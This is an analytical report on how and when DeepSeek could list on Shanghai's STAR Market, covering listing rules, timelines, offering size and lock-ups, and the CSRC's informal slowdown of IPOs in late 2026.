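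However, investors who want a listing may be unable to force one. Chinese venture capital contracts often include redemption rights, which oblige the company or its founder to buy back investors' shares if the company has not listed by a certain date. Such a clause would put pressure on Liang. The published accounts of DeepSeek's two rounds mention neither redemption rights nor a listing deadline. The contracts could still contain them, but this seems unlikely, because investors who asked for better terms in the second round were told there was no room to negotiate, according to 科创板日报. The investors also have no votes they could use to press for a listing later.

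Their lock-up also gives them a reason to be patient. 动察Beating calculates that if DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, second-round investors could sell in 2029 at the earliest, three years after they invested, and first-round investors in 2031, five years after they invested. If the lock-ups do run from the date of investment, a listing in 2028 instead of 2027 might not delay their first sale, unless the exchange's own rules held them for longer.

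The pressure to list soon therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek itself. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) reports that Liang had said he was in no hurry to list. Yet in October, when the money was almost secured, Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek would restructure after the round to prepare for a possible IPO in early 2027. The new funding does not let employees sell their shares, so giving them a way to sell remains a reason to list.

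## The steps and tests of a Shanghai STAR Market listing

If CITIC Securities files for tutoring in December 2026, DeepSeek's shares could realistically start trading in September 2027 at the earliest. The company seems to meet the STAR Market's main tests, although only a prospectus could confirm that it meets some of them. Most of its new investors may have to wait until 2030 or later to sell.

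### Conversion and tutoring

DeepSeek first has to become a joint-stock company. Its shareholders decide on the conversion, which usually takes a few months at most and shows up in the public company register.

A STAR Market applicant must have operated for at least three years, according to *聚焦中国资本市场深化改革与高质量发展* (2026), the accounting firm PwC's guide to the rules in force on 30 June 2026. A company that converts its net assets into shares at book value can count those years from its founding as a limited company. DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, passed three years in July 2026. If it instead revalued its assets for the conversion, the count would start again and DeepSeek could not apply until about the end of 2029.

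The conversion also sets the number of shares. DeepSeek's registered capital is about 20 million yuan, and a STAR Market company needs share capital of at least 30 million yuan after its offering. DeepSeek can easily close the gap by turning a small part of the money it has raised into share capital.

The next step is tutoring, in which the investment bank trains the company's directors and main shareholders in their legal duties and corrects weaknesses in the company's accounts and controls. The CSRC's tutoring rules set a minimum of three months in principle, after which its local office has up to 20 working days to check the result. The tutoring filing is public and names the bank. When the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory entered tutoring in May 2026, Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026) reported from the disclosure that its banks were CITIC Securities and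 CSC Financial.

### The exchange's review and CSRC registration

Once the company and its sponsor submit the application, the exchange has five working days to decide whether to accept it. If it does, the draft prospectus, the audit report and the opinions of the sponsor and lawyers appear on the exchange's website. The public would then see DeepSeek's accounts for the first time.

The exchange's reviewers have 20 working days to send their first written questions, and 10 working days after each set of answers to ask more. The questions and answers become public. The company has up to three months in total to reply, and the exchange and the CSRC together have another three months. Under these limits, a review should take no more than six months, but a suspension can make it longer.

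The CSRC gets involved well before its formal review. After the company answers the first round of questions, the exchange must decide whether it fits national industrial policy and the purpose of the STAR Market, and report this to the CSRC. The CSRC discusses the report within five working days, and the exchange must deal with any points it raises before holding its own concluding meeting. The exchange must also consult the CSRC about applications that are highly sensitive, without precedent or the subject of intense public attention. DeepSeek's application would probably be all three, so the CSRC could influence it from the start.

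The exchange's listing committee then votes on the application and publishes the result. It rarely rejects a company, so reaching the committee is the harder part. Together, the mainland exchanges' committees passed 99 of the 103 companies they considered in the first half of 2026, and 39 of 40 between July and early November, according to Yicai Global.

After a favourable vote, the CSRC has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse. It can also send the application back with new questions. A company that the exchange or the CSRC turns down must wait six months before applying again. Registration lasts a year, and the company chooses when in that year to sell its shares.

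Inspections can interrupt the listing process. About every three months, a lottery picks 20 percent of newly accepted applicants for a check of their premises and books. Inspectors have a month to start and two months to finish, with a possible one-month extension. The CSRC and the exchange can also order an inspection if they find something suspicious. Withdrawing the application doesn't stop an inspection that is under way.

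### Pricing and the first days of trading

Once registered, the company sets its offer price, normally by collecting bids from professional investors. It can also agree on a price directly with its lead bank. It then publishes the final prospectus and the offer price.

Individuals can trade STAR Market shares only if they have at least two years' trading experience and have kept an average of at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts over the previous 20 trading days. A DeepSeek listing there would therefore be open to fewer small investors than one on the main board, where neither condition applies. A new stock's price can move without limit for the first five trading days, and by up to 20 percent a day after that.

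### Which financial standard DeepSeek could use

A company needs to meet only one of the STAR Market's financial standards. The market value used in each standard is an estimate of what the company will be worth when it lists.

| Standard | Minimum market value | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first option | 1 billion yuan | Profits in both of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan |
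| 1, second option | 1 billion yuan | A profit and revenue of at least 100 million yuan in the latest year |
| 2 | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year; research spending of at least 15 percent of revenue over three years |
| 3 | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year; net cash of at least 100 million yuan from operations over three years |
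| 4 | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year |
| 5 | 4 billion yuan | No minimum revenue or profit; advanced technology and further conditions for each industry |

DeepSeek reportedly lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, so it probably cannot use the first standard. The fourth looks easiest to meet. DeepSeek's second funding round valued it at about 200 times the required 3 billion yuan. Its reported revenue of 475 million yuan in those seven months is also already well over the minimum.

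But the minimum applies to the latest full year, so the application date matters. Accounts that DeepSeek finishes in December 2026 can run to September at the latest. The latest full year would then be 2025, and DeepSeek's revenue for that year is not public. If it was under 300 million yuan, DeepSeek would have to use another standard or wait for its audited 2026 results. An application in spring 2027 would avoid the problem if the press figures are roughly right.

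A company that lists without a profit joins the STAR Market's "growth tier". Its short name includes a U, and individuals must sign an extra risk statement before buying its shares. It leaves the tier if, for example, it makes a profit and has at least 100 million yuan in revenue in one year. China Securities Journal (2026) reported that by 21 July 2026, 63 of the board's 611 companies had listed without a profit, and 24 had used the fifth standard.

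### The no-profit route for AI companies

Until recently the fifth standard was mostly for drug developers. By June 2025 no company had listed under it for two years, according to Yicai's *Shanghai's Star Market to Launch 'Growth Tier' to Back Tech Startups*. The CSRC then revived the standard and said it would extend it to AI, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy, which includes drones and air taxis.

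AI companies had to wait another year for detailed criteria. In June 2026 Wu Qing, the CSRC's chairman, promised to "actively support" listings by good developers of large models (Global Times, *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field*, 2026). That week the exchange published criteria for model developers that do not yet have much revenue in *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, its Guideline No. 10.

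Above all, an applicant must have at least one model that has "launched and achieved large-scale application", in the English wording of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). It can show this with its number of users, recent use of its models and their download rankings. DeepSeek should pass easily because its models are free and its chatbot is widely used.

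Applicants must also show a prominent position in their industry and a technical lead, for instance through a year of rankings in leading model tests. DeepSeek is no longer first among open-weight developers, but the guideline does not require first place.

Two other conditions suit DeepSeek less well. In its drafting notes on the guideline, the exchange treats investment by experienced professional investors as an important sign of a company's standing. Those investors must have held their shares for a minimum period, and DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. An applicant must also have a definite plan for making money from its models. Liang has told investors that he regards products as by-products of research, so DeepSeek's prospectus would have to be more specific than he has been in private.

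DeepSeek will probably prefer the fourth standard if its accounts qualify, because the test is numerical and doesn't depend on a judgement about the company's technology and prospects. The fifth is a fallback if the company wants to apply before its 2026 accounts are ready.

### Control, independence and accounts

Whichever standard it uses, DeepSeek also has to show that it is a technology company. AI is on the STAR Market's list of eligible industries, and the exchange's June 2026 draft rules keep it there. The usual tests include spending at least 5 percent of revenue on research over three years and having at least 10 percent of staff in research. A software company must spend at least 10 percent of revenue on research but does not need the seven patents required of other companies. DeepSeek should meet these tests comfortably.

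The same person must have controlled the applicant for the past two years. Liang has controlled DeepSeek since its founding and still owns more than two-thirds of it, so this is one of the tests DeepSeek is most likely to pass.

DeepSeek is less certain to pass the test on keeping key people, which requires that an applicant has had no seriously harmful change among its directors, senior managers and core technical staff in the past two years. DeepSeek has lost at least three prominent researchers to competitors. Whether they count depends partly on whom DeepSeek names as core technical staff in its prospectus. The exchange would probably ask about researchers as well known as Guo Daya even if DeepSeek didn't name them. Hiring a first finance chief should not be a problem, since it fills a gap.

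An applicant must also be independent of its controlling shareholder's other companies. Those companies may not compete with the applicant in a way that seriously harms it, and their dealings with it must be fair. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund firm, does not sell AI models, but it paid for DeepSeek's early research. A prospectus would have to show whether DeepSeek still relies on High-Flyer's money, computers or staff. If dealings with Liang's companies made up a large share of DeepSeek's revenue, costs or profit (the guide gives 30 percent as an example), DeepSeek would have to explain why it did not depend on him and how it would reduce those dealings. The separation also matters because the STAR Market bars companies whose main business is finance or investment.

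To list, DeepSeek needs accountants to give an unqualified opinion, meaning that they found no significant problem, on both its financial statements and its internal controls. Nobody outside the company can know yet whether they will. The earliest accounts may be the hardest to audit, because DeepSeek began as a unit of the fund High-Flyer and would have to separate its costs from the fund's.

A company normally has to cancel certain side agreements with investors before it applies. These include share buyback promises that could change who controls the company or seriously harm other shareholders. If DeepSeek's private contracts contain such promises, it would probably have to remove them.

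### How fast technology companies have listed

Chinese policy favoured technology listings throughout the year before the slowdown. The CSRC's June 2025 reforms created the growth tier and a confidential pre-review. In March 2026 the government's annual work report proposed a regular "green channel" for companies working on key technologies, according to *SSE: Steadily Advance the Expansion of Industries* (Qi, 2026). China Securities Journal reported that in June, along with the new rules for AI, the CSRC promised to introduce shelf offerings sooner, which let a company register once and sell its shares in several batches.

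Pre-review is the measure most likely to save DeepSeek time. The exchange reads a company's draft application and asks its questions before the formal submission, without publishing anything. If nothing important changes afterwards, it asks no more questions during the formal review. To qualify, a company must be working on key technologies or meet another special condition, and must show that early disclosure could seriously harm its business. DeepSeek could plausibly argue that revealing its chip supplies or unreleased models would cause such harm. The tutoring filing would still be public, so pre-review could not completely hide DeepSeek's listing plans.

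The memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was the first company to list after a pre-review, according to Deloitte, which worked on its IPO. The exchange had asked CXMT two rounds of questions in November 2025, the news aggregator Particle.news reported. The exchange accepted the formal application on 30 December, according to Zhitong Finance's *Changxin Technology's Science and Technology Innovation Board IPO has been accepted* (2025).

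Even so, the exchange suspended CXMT's review, resuming it on 17 May 2026, the day CXMT filed a prospectus with updated figures. The exchange probably suspended the review because CXMT's accounts were out of date, as an applicant's financial statements are valid for only six months, or nine with an extension. The listing committee approved CXMT ten days after the review resumed (Global Times, *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC*, 2026). The CSRC's registration took effect on 12 June (Wei, *Memory Chip Giant CXMT Gets Final Nod for Chinese Mainland's Largest IPO*, 2026). CXMT started trading on 27 July, almost seven months after the exchange accepted its application.

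The robot maker Unitree was the other prominent fast case. Yicai Global reports that Unitree and CXMT needed three to six months for registration. CXMT took about five and a half, so Unitree presumably took close to three. The listing committee also approved Moore Threads quickly, 88 days after the exchange accepted its application (Niu, 2025, *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*), and the company listed about two months later.

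### When DeepSeek could start trading

The table uses these cases to estimate when DeepSeek could start trading if CITIC files for tutoring on 15 December 2026, DeepSeek converts in time and its 2026 accounts are ready by April. The fast column assumes a three-month wait for registration, and the other uses CXMT's 164 days. Both then add the 45 days CXMT took to go from registration to trading.

| Step | At the fastest recent pace | At CXMT's pace |
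|---|---|---|
| Tutoring starts | 15 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Minimum tutoring period ends | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| CSRC's local office finishes its check | Mid-April | Mid-April |
| Exchange accepts the application | About 20 April | About 20 April |
| CSRC registers the offering | About 20 July | About 1 October |
| Trading starts | Early September | Mid-November |

DeepSeek could go faster if the exchange completed a pre-review while CITIC was still tutoring the company. CXMT started trading only 71 days after its review resumed. If DeepSeek took the same time from 20 April, it would start trading around the end of June, just within the second quarter of 2027, the earliest date Gordon mentioned in July. But everything would have to go right, and it is not clear whether the exchange would start a pre-review before the tutoring ended.

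Under the normal procedure, the three-month minimum for tutoring alone all but rules out trading in the first quarter of 2027.

Even an early September listing is optimistic, because all the fast cases date from before the slowdown and the regulator can informally hold up an application even if DeepSeek meets every published requirement. An inspection could add two or three months. A slower review would require newer accounts, since DeepSeek's 2026 accounts would expire at the end of June 2027, or at the end of September with an extension. The same rules probably delayed CXMT.

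### How much DeepSeek would have to sell

A company must normally sell at least 25 percent of its shares in an IPO, or 10 percent if its share capital exceeds 400 million yuan. Share capital is the total nominal value of the shares, usually 1 yuan each, not their market value. With its present capital, DeepSeek would fall under the 25 percent rule despite its high valuation. But it will almost certainly create more than 400 million shares when it converts to a joint-stock company, so the 10 percent minimum would apply.

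Suppose DeepSeek is worth 605.5 billion yuan before the IPO, the value implied by its second funding round, and sells only new shares. If the new shares make up 10 percent of the enlarged company, the old ones make up 90 percent:

605.5 ÷ 0.9 = 672.8 billion yuan for the whole company after the IPO

672.8 − 605.5 = 67.3 billion yuan of new money

At 25 percent, DeepSeek would have to raise about 202 billion yuan, which is more than it raised in both private rounds.

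DeepSeek's minimum of 67.3 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, would be more than CXMT raised. CXMT originally planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, which would have made its IPO the second-largest in the STAR Market's history, after the chipmaker SMIC's. It ended up selling 6.688 billion shares for more than 57.9 billion yuan, the roughly $8 billion in Gordon's account. An option to sell extra shares could bring CXMT's total to about 66.6 billion yuan, just under DeepSeek's minimum. A similar option, which allows up to 15 percent more shares, would raise DeepSeek's minimum to about 77 billion yuan if used in full.

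DeepSeek and CXMT may have had similar valuations. CXMT planned to sell at least 10 percent of its shares, according to Particle.news' *CXMT Wins Shanghai Star Market Approval for Major IPO*. If it sold exactly 10 percent, its offer price valued it at about 579 billion yuan. But CXMT had revenue of 61.8 billion yuan in 2025 and 50.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even by Liang's figure from September, DeepSeek was earning only about 6.7 billion yuan a year, so buyers of its shares would be paying mostly for future growth.

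The minimum rises with the valuation. If investors valued DeepSeek at 1 trillion yuan before the IPO, it would have to sell at least 111 billion yuan of new shares, so it could not make a small offering just to get a public price for its stock.

DeepSeek would also have to explain in its prospectus why it needed the money and how it would spend it. This could be awkward so soon after it raised 105.5 billion yuan privately. It could point to its planned data centres, if it can buy enough chips to fill them.

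If DeepSeek offers at least 400 million shares, it could sell up to half of them to strategic investors. Up to 35 such investors can buy at the offer price if they agree to hold their shares for at least a year. One of DeepSeek's own funds put about 175 million yuan into CXMT's IPO as a strategic investor, 金融界 reported. A subsidiary of DeepSeek's sponsor would also have to buy some of the shares and hold them for two years. If CITIC Securities becomes the sponsor, that purchase would add to the stake it bought in the second round.

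### When existing shareholders could sell

Anyone who held shares before an IPO must wait at least a year after the listing to sell them. This includes the national AI fund, which did not agree to a separate lock-up when it invested in June.

Investors who buy newly issued shares in the six months before a company applies to list face a longer lock-up. They may not sell those shares for three years from the date the company registers the capital increase. The rule makes it harder to buy shares cheaply just before a listing and sell them soon afterwards.

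DeepSeek's second round closed in October 2026 and appeared in the company register in November. If DeepSeek applied before some point in May 2027, the new shares would therefore fall under this rule, and their owners could not sell until November 2029. The April application in the timetable above falls just inside the six months. If DeepSeek waited a few weeks longer, only the general one-year rule would apply to shares that investors held independently of Liang.

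One of Caijing's sources thought the second-round lock-up might be three years, possibly because the rule would require that if DeepSeek applied soon after the round.

Most of DeepSeek's investors may have to wait longer to sell, however, because of how they hold their shares. A controlling shareholder and anyone acting in concert with him cannot sell for three years after the listing. Liang's company manages Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds nearly all the second-round shares. The exchange could reasonably treat that partnership's shares, and those of the first-round partnership, as Liang's under this rule.

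If DeepSeek is still losing money when it lists, the controlling shareholder faces a stricter lock-up. Until the company makes a profit, he and those acting with him cannot sell shares during the first three full financial years after the listing. In each of the next two years, they can sell no more than 2 percent of the company.

| Shares | Earliest sale after a September 2027 listing |
|---|---|
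| National AI fund's shares from June 2026 | September 2028 |
| Shares under the six-month rule, if held independently of Liang | November 2029 |
| Shares treated as Liang's, if DeepSeek is profitable | September 2030 |
| Shares treated as Liang's, if DeepSeek remains unprofitable | January 2031, with annual limits |

The last two rows are inferred from the rules, not from a reported decision. The exchange might look through the partnerships and treat the outside investors separately. DeepSeek could also transfer the shares to the investors directly, perhaps as part of the restructuring that Bloomberg's sources mentioned in October. But if the shares come from the controlling shareholder in the six months before an application, his lock-up still applies to them. To avoid that, DeepSeek would have to restructure at least six months before it applies, which would delay the listing.

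Employees would also have to wait to sell their shares. Those who already own shares must wait at least a year after the listing. If DeepSeek grants staff options before it applies and they exercise them after the listing, they must hold those shares for three years from the date of exercise. If the company is unprofitable, core technical staff may have to wait up to three full financial years, even if they leave in the meantime.

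## How the regulator slowed new listings in the second half of 2026

CXMT listed quickly in July 2026, but in October, under much the same written rules, the mainland exchanges accepted no new applications. The CSRC appears to have slowed listings by privately telling investment banks to wait, while applications sat longer between the formal steps. It had not announced a change, and hardly any company received a refusal.

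### How a regulator can delay a listing without refusing it

Window guidance is an informal instruction from a regulator to the firms it supervises, often given in a meeting or by telephone. A company cannot easily challenge it because there is no written decision to appeal. Banks usually follow it because the CSRC supervises them and influences all their other applications. They have little to gain by pressing ahead with one client's IPO.

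The registration-based system leaves room for such guidance because its deadlines cover only parts of the process. For example, the exchange's five-day limit for accepting an application doesn't start until the bank submits it. Applications become public only once the exchange accepts them, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have stopped applying or the exchange has stopped accepting applications.

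During the inquiry stage, the exchange can ask more questions, and an inspection or out-of-date accounts can interrupt the review. Jinlianjie, a STAR Market applicant, entered the queue on 29 June 2026. Two days later a lottery selected it for an on-site inspection, and it withdrew in November, according to 王's (2026) monthly review of the IPO market, *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升*.

The exchange also decides when its listing committee meets. Once the committee approves a company, the CSRC can ask further questions before registering the offering. Even a registered company may have to wait, since it has a year to sell its shares and its bank can advise a delay. In early December, seven companies had registered but not yet launched their offerings, according to 中财网's *IPO节奏阶段性放缓 新股首日平均涨272%显稀缺性* (2026). Some of them may have been preparing, since even CXMT took 45 days to go from registration to trading.

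Formal refusals were rare before the slowdown too. The STAR Market had accepted 975 applications by 24 October 2025, and 339 of them had failed, according to 上交所 (2025), the Shanghai exchange's weekly bulletin. The listing committee had voted down 15 and the CSRC had refused to register one. The other 323 ended without a formal refusal, in most cases probably because the company withdrew.

### The October fall and the reports of a pause

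The CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 8.5 percent in October 2026. That was its worst month in more than a decade, according to Reuters' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports* (2026). Technology shares had fallen much further. The STAR 50, an index of 50 large STAR Market companies, was down about 40 percent from its July peak. The investment bank CICC put the fall at nearly 45 percent from the end of June, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, republished as 中金在线's *IPO要暂停了？* (2026).

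The authorities responded on 2 November with measures to support share prices. They improved a loan programme for companies that buy back their own shares, and the central bank announced a 100 billion yuan swap operation for the next day. In the swap, brokers, funds and insurers exchange some of their assets for ones they can more easily use to raise cash for buying shares.

The Financial Times was the first to report a pause in IPOs, on 3 November. Three people with knowledge of the discussions told the newspaper that the CSRC had met investment banks over the previous few days and given them window guidance to pause IPOs. It had also suspended large share sales by existing shareholders, and both measures were to last until markets recovered. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it.

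A narrower Reuters report on 4 November described guidance to slow IPOs by AI and chip companies. Reuters also said that the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory (YMTC) had put its 33 billion yuan offering on hold, probably until the first half of 2027.

On 5 November, Cailianshe reported that, according to several people in the industry, some brokers had been told to slow or even stop their IPO work. These people said this was probably a tightening rather than a ban on all listings. An experienced investment banker expected the authorities to be most careful about large offerings, which might have to wait for a better moment.

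All three accounts describe informal pressure on IPOs around the start of November, but they disagree about its extent. Later events fit a selective slowdown better than a complete halt. The dairy company Jule began taking orders for its new shares on 4 November, the day after the Financial Times report, according to 东方财富网's *IPO有所降温 10月IPO“零受理” 新股发行家数创年内新低* (2026). Later that month a listing committee approved the server maker xFusion, which wants to raise 8 billion yuan, so the guidance did not stop every review of a large technology company. But xFusion still had to register and sell its shares, and the CSRC could delay it at either step.

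### Where the slowdown shows in the figures

IPO reviews were already falling before the reported meetings with banks. The table's monthly counts of reviews and listings up to October come from 中金在线's *10月仅4家上会，A股IPO持续降温* (2026), and its November counts come from 王.

| Month in 2026 | Applications accepted | Companies reviewed by a listing committee | Companies that began trading |
|---|---|---|---|
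| July | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| August | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| September | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| October | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| November | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Reviews fell every month from July to October, but the number of companies starting to trade kept rising until September because companies that had already passed review were still selling their shares. The fall in reviews closely follows the fall in technology shares. If window guidance explains the drop in reviews, the CSRC must have given some before November, and the meetings the Financial Times described only reinforced it. Cailianshe mentions a rumour from September that robot companies would have trouble listing if they were not prominent enough in their industry.

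The regulator slowed new listings before the committee vote, by limiting how many companies entered the queue and how many reached a committee. The committees themselves did not become stricter. They passed 96 percent of the companies they reviewed in the first half of 2026 and 97.5 percent of those they reviewed between July and early November, according to figures from the data firm Wind reported by Yicai Global. They passed all six companies they reviewed in November.

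On 29 November, 370 companies were waiting, 205 more than a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *11月IPO“控速”* (2026). The committees would need almost two years to review them all at the first half's average of about 17 a month, and more than seven years at October's pace of four. The queue was too long for unready applicants to explain October's drop, although some companies that applied in June were probably not ready for a committee by then. Reviews do not always slow down late in the year, either. In one week of December 2025, the committees reviewed nine companies, 智通財經 (2025) reported, almost as many as in October and November 2026 combined.

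Terminations are a less reliable sign. Yicai Global counted 43 between July and early November, compared with 32 in the first half, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Many of the companies were chip makers. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Yicai Global that the main reason is often that a company's results no longer meet the listing requirements, and that chip companies face excess stock and uncertain supply chains. From January to late November, there were 87 terminations, 13 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. All but one were withdrawals.

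A company can withdraw its listing application because of pressure from a regulator, a bad quarter or both, and the public record seldom shows which. Newmed Medical, which makes artificial heart valves, withdrew its STAR Market application in November, less than five months after the exchange accepted it. The company was still losing money and had revenue of only 58 million yuan in 2025. DeepSeek is also reportedly unprofitable, but its revenue is much larger.

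### How much of the drop is seasonal

Comparing the six applications accepted since July with the 242 accepted in the first half exaggerates the slowdown, because companies rush to apply every June before their accounts from the previous year-end expire. In June 2026 the exchanges accepted 198 applications, 82 percent of the first half's total.

The same thing happened in 2025, when the exchanges accepted 150 applications in June and only 27 from January to May, according to Huang's (2025) *China’s IPO Pipeline Swells as Twice as Many Filings Accepted in June*. They accepted 41 on June 30 alone. June was even busier in 2022 and 2023, with 324 and 246 acceptances, according to 环球网's *上半年A股IPO受理加速,6月迎受理高峰*.

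A fairer test is to compare how sharply acceptances fell after each year's rush. Cailianshe reported 248 acceptances by early November 2026, up 27.18 percent from a year earlier, which implies about 195 by early November 2025. Of those, 177 came in the first half of 2025, leaving about 18 for the following four months.

| Year | Accepted in the first half | Accepted from July to early November | Second figure as a share of the first |
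|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 177 | about 18 | 10% |
| 2026 | 242 | 6 | 2.5% |

If 2026 had followed the pattern of 2025, the exchanges would have accepted about 25 applications after June. They accepted six. Most of the fall from 242 is therefore seasonal, but there was still a real slowdown. The slowdown may be slightly larger than this comparison suggests if 2025 was a cautious year, or smaller if companies rushed to apply in June 2026 because they thought share prices were at a peak.

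The slowdown also affected the STAR Market. It accepted 49 IPO applications in the first half, 24 of them from loss-making companies, according to China Securities Journal. By 22 November the total for the year was 53, according to 第一财经's *上周无新增IPO受理企业* (2026), so the market had accepted only four more, including YMTC's, in almost five months.

### Whether fewer new shares support the market

The regulator reasons that new shares compete with existing ones for the same money. An investor may sell 10,000 yuan of other shares to buy 10,000 yuan of shares in an IPO. The company then spends the cash on factories or computers, so the money leaves the stock market, at least for a while. Chinese commentators call this the "blood-drawing" effect. The securities analyst Li Leilei told 中金在线 that slower reviews reduce the effect and give the market time to recover.

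The market had a lot of new supply to absorb. The accounting firm KPMG counted 79 mainland IPOs in the first half of 2026 in its *中国内地与香港IPO市场* (2026). They raised 100.5 billion yuan, 87 percent more than a year earlier. CXMT followed in July and raised 66.6 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *A股IPO节奏或迎再平衡* (2026). That total suggests that it used its option to sell extra shares.

Estimates of the money IPOs raised in the first eleven months range from about 216 to 230 billion yuan, far less than the roughly 2 trillion yuan of shares that investors traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen on 4 November alone. Turnover overstates the money available, because investors can use the same cash for many trades, whereas an IPO takes it out of the market. Even so, IPOs on this scale seem unlikely to have caused a 40 percent fall in the STAR 50.

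The timing doesn't fit well either. New offerings raised about 11 billion yuan in October, less than half as much as in September, and the CSI 300 then had its worst month in years. CXMT's huge offering did take place near the peak in technology shares. It may have drawn money from other chip companies, or CXMT may simply have sold its shares when prices were high.

Earlier halts offer little support for the theory that limiting new listings helps share prices. In July 2015, during a crash, the authorities stopped IPOs completely, but the Shanghai market still fell to a new low in late August. The CSRC announced in November that IPOs would resume. New shares strained the market more then, because investors had to pay in advance for all the shares they applied for, and large IPOs temporarily tied up far more money than they raised. Since 2016 investors have paid only for the shares they receive,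 so the case for a halt is weaker now.

The CSRC announced the next big tightening publicly on 27 August 2023, saying it would slow IPOs for a time to balance the needs of companies and investors. The exchanges accepted 702 applications in 2023 but only 77 in 2024, according to 汉坤 (2025), a review by the law firm Han Kun. Terminations rose from 268 to 423. By CICC's account, mainland shares reached their low only around September 2024, more than a year after the announcement. They recovered when the authorities cut interest rates and introduced programmes to finance share purchases.

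In both episodes shares fell further after the supply of new ones had shrunk, so the slowdown of 2026 is unlikely to revive the market by itself. The halts may still have helped, since the authorities stop IPOs when shares are already falling and nobody knows how much further prices would have dropped otherwise. A halt may also reassure investors that the government wants prices to rise.

Slowing new listings also lengthens the queue, leaves companies without the money, and prevents venture capital funds from selling their stakes and investing in new start-ups. After 2023, IPOs took almost two years to recover. They raised only 67.4 billion yuan in 2024 and, after the CSRC eased its curbs, 128 billion in 2025, according to finews.asia's *Mainland China IPOs Nearly Double in 2025* (2026).

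Some companies would have waited even without guidance. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip maker, suspended IPO plans for its American subsidiary Solidigm on 23 October because of falling chip shares and pressure from South Korean regulators, according to 钛媒体's *武汉和长江存储等了二十年，A股却散席了*. Li said companies in China also hesitate to sell shares when investors will pay less for them. This probably explains part of the slowdown, although investors still wanted the few new shares on offer in November. All five of that month's new stocks rose on their first day, and three more than doubled.

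### Where things stood in early December

The CSRC had still not publicly announced or confirmed a pause. The nearest thing to an official statement came on 27 November, after a State Council meeting on the stock market. According to 金融界, regulators said they would give more targeted support to listings by good technology companies, provided the market remained stable. They would also keep out "pseudo-tech" companies and those that inflated their results.

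金融界 took this to mean that the regulators might rebalance the pace of IPOs. The wording could support a faster or a slower pace, because it promises help to technology companies but makes that help depend on the market. The CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, held a meeting later that day. The CSRC's account of it, which the news site 每经网 republished as *中国证监会传达学习贯彻国务院常务会议精神* (2026), calls for strict control of which companies list and for "counter-cyclical adjustment", which in practice can mean fewer IPOs when prices fall. It also leaves the pace unclear, giving no target or date for new listings.

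The November figures are mixed. Committees reviewed two more companies than in October, and the exchanges accepted three applications after accepting none in October, but all three acceptances appear to date from the first half of the month. Only five companies began trading. They raised 3 billion yuan, the lowest monthly total since March 2025.

中金在线 suggested in early November that ten or more reviews a month would show that the tightening was easing, but November had far fewer. Late December should provide a better test, because accounts to the end of June expire on 31 December and companies have a reason to apply before then, as CXMT did in 2025. If the exchanges accept almost no applications in the last week of 2026, the time of year will be a much less plausible explanation for the slowdown.

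### What Yangtze Memory's delay suggests for DeepSeek

YMTC had strong official support. The national chip investment fund owns around 23 percent of the company, which makes memory chips that China would otherwise have to import. It was one of only two companies whose applications the exchanges accepted in August. The Shanghai exchange sent its first questions within nine working days, less than half the time allowed, according to 金融界's *长江存储科创板IPO审核状态变更为“已问询”* (2026). Even so, the offering was reportedly on hold two months later.

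Official support therefore seems to have got YMTC into the queue and sped up its review, but did not exempt it from waiting when the market fell. The likely reason is the size of its planned offering, which at 33 billion yuan is three times what all new offerings raised in October. At its latest valuation, DeepSeek would have to sell at least 67.3 billion yuan of shares, about twice as much. DeepSeek also loses money, and the state owns less than 5 percent of it. If the CSRC made YMTC wait, it has even more reason to make DeepSeek wait in a similar market.

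YMTC may not have minded the slowdown much. It made a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than it wants to raise, so it can wait to sell its shares until prices are better. The figures in its prospectus run to March and will be out of date by the end of the year, even with an extension. A delay into 2027 would let it return with new accounts. DeepSeek has no such profits, but it raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round, so it can wait too.

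The slowdown does not have to stop DeepSeek from starting the process in December. A tutoring filing puts no new shares on the market, and the company could not apply to list for at least three months afterwards. CITIC Securities could make the filing during the slowdown so that DeepSeek is ready when reviews speed up. The bank might still prefer to wait, because investors would learn from the filing that an exceptionally large IPO was coming, and the CSRC would not welcome that news while it is trying to support prices.

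YMTC's progress will help indicate when DeepSeek could list. YMTC is months ahead and would probably sell its shares first, and DeepSeek's bank is one of its two sponsors. Together the two offerings would raise at least 100 billion yuan, more than two-fifths of what all mainland IPOs raised in the first eleven months of 2026, so the CSRC would probably want to space them out. If YMTC lists in the first half of 2027, as Reuters reported it might, DeepSeek could follow in the autumn without much conflict. If YMTC is still waiting in the summer, DeepSeek is very unlikely to list in September.

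Past halts give a wide range for how long this one could last. If it lasted as long as the 2015 halt, counting from November 2026, it would end around March 2027, before DeepSeek could apply. After the tightening of August 2023, applications did not recover until June 2025. A delay that long would keep DeepSeek waiting until the second half of 2028.

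## Why revenue from state-backed customers is under scrutiny

The CSRC started holding back humanoid robot makers about two months before the reported pause in November. According to people familiar with the matter, regulators doubted that orders from projects funded by local governments reflected commercial demand. No report describes similar doubts about DeepSeek, but the company has not published a customer list, and some of its new shareholders may be customers.

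### Unitree's debut and the September guidance

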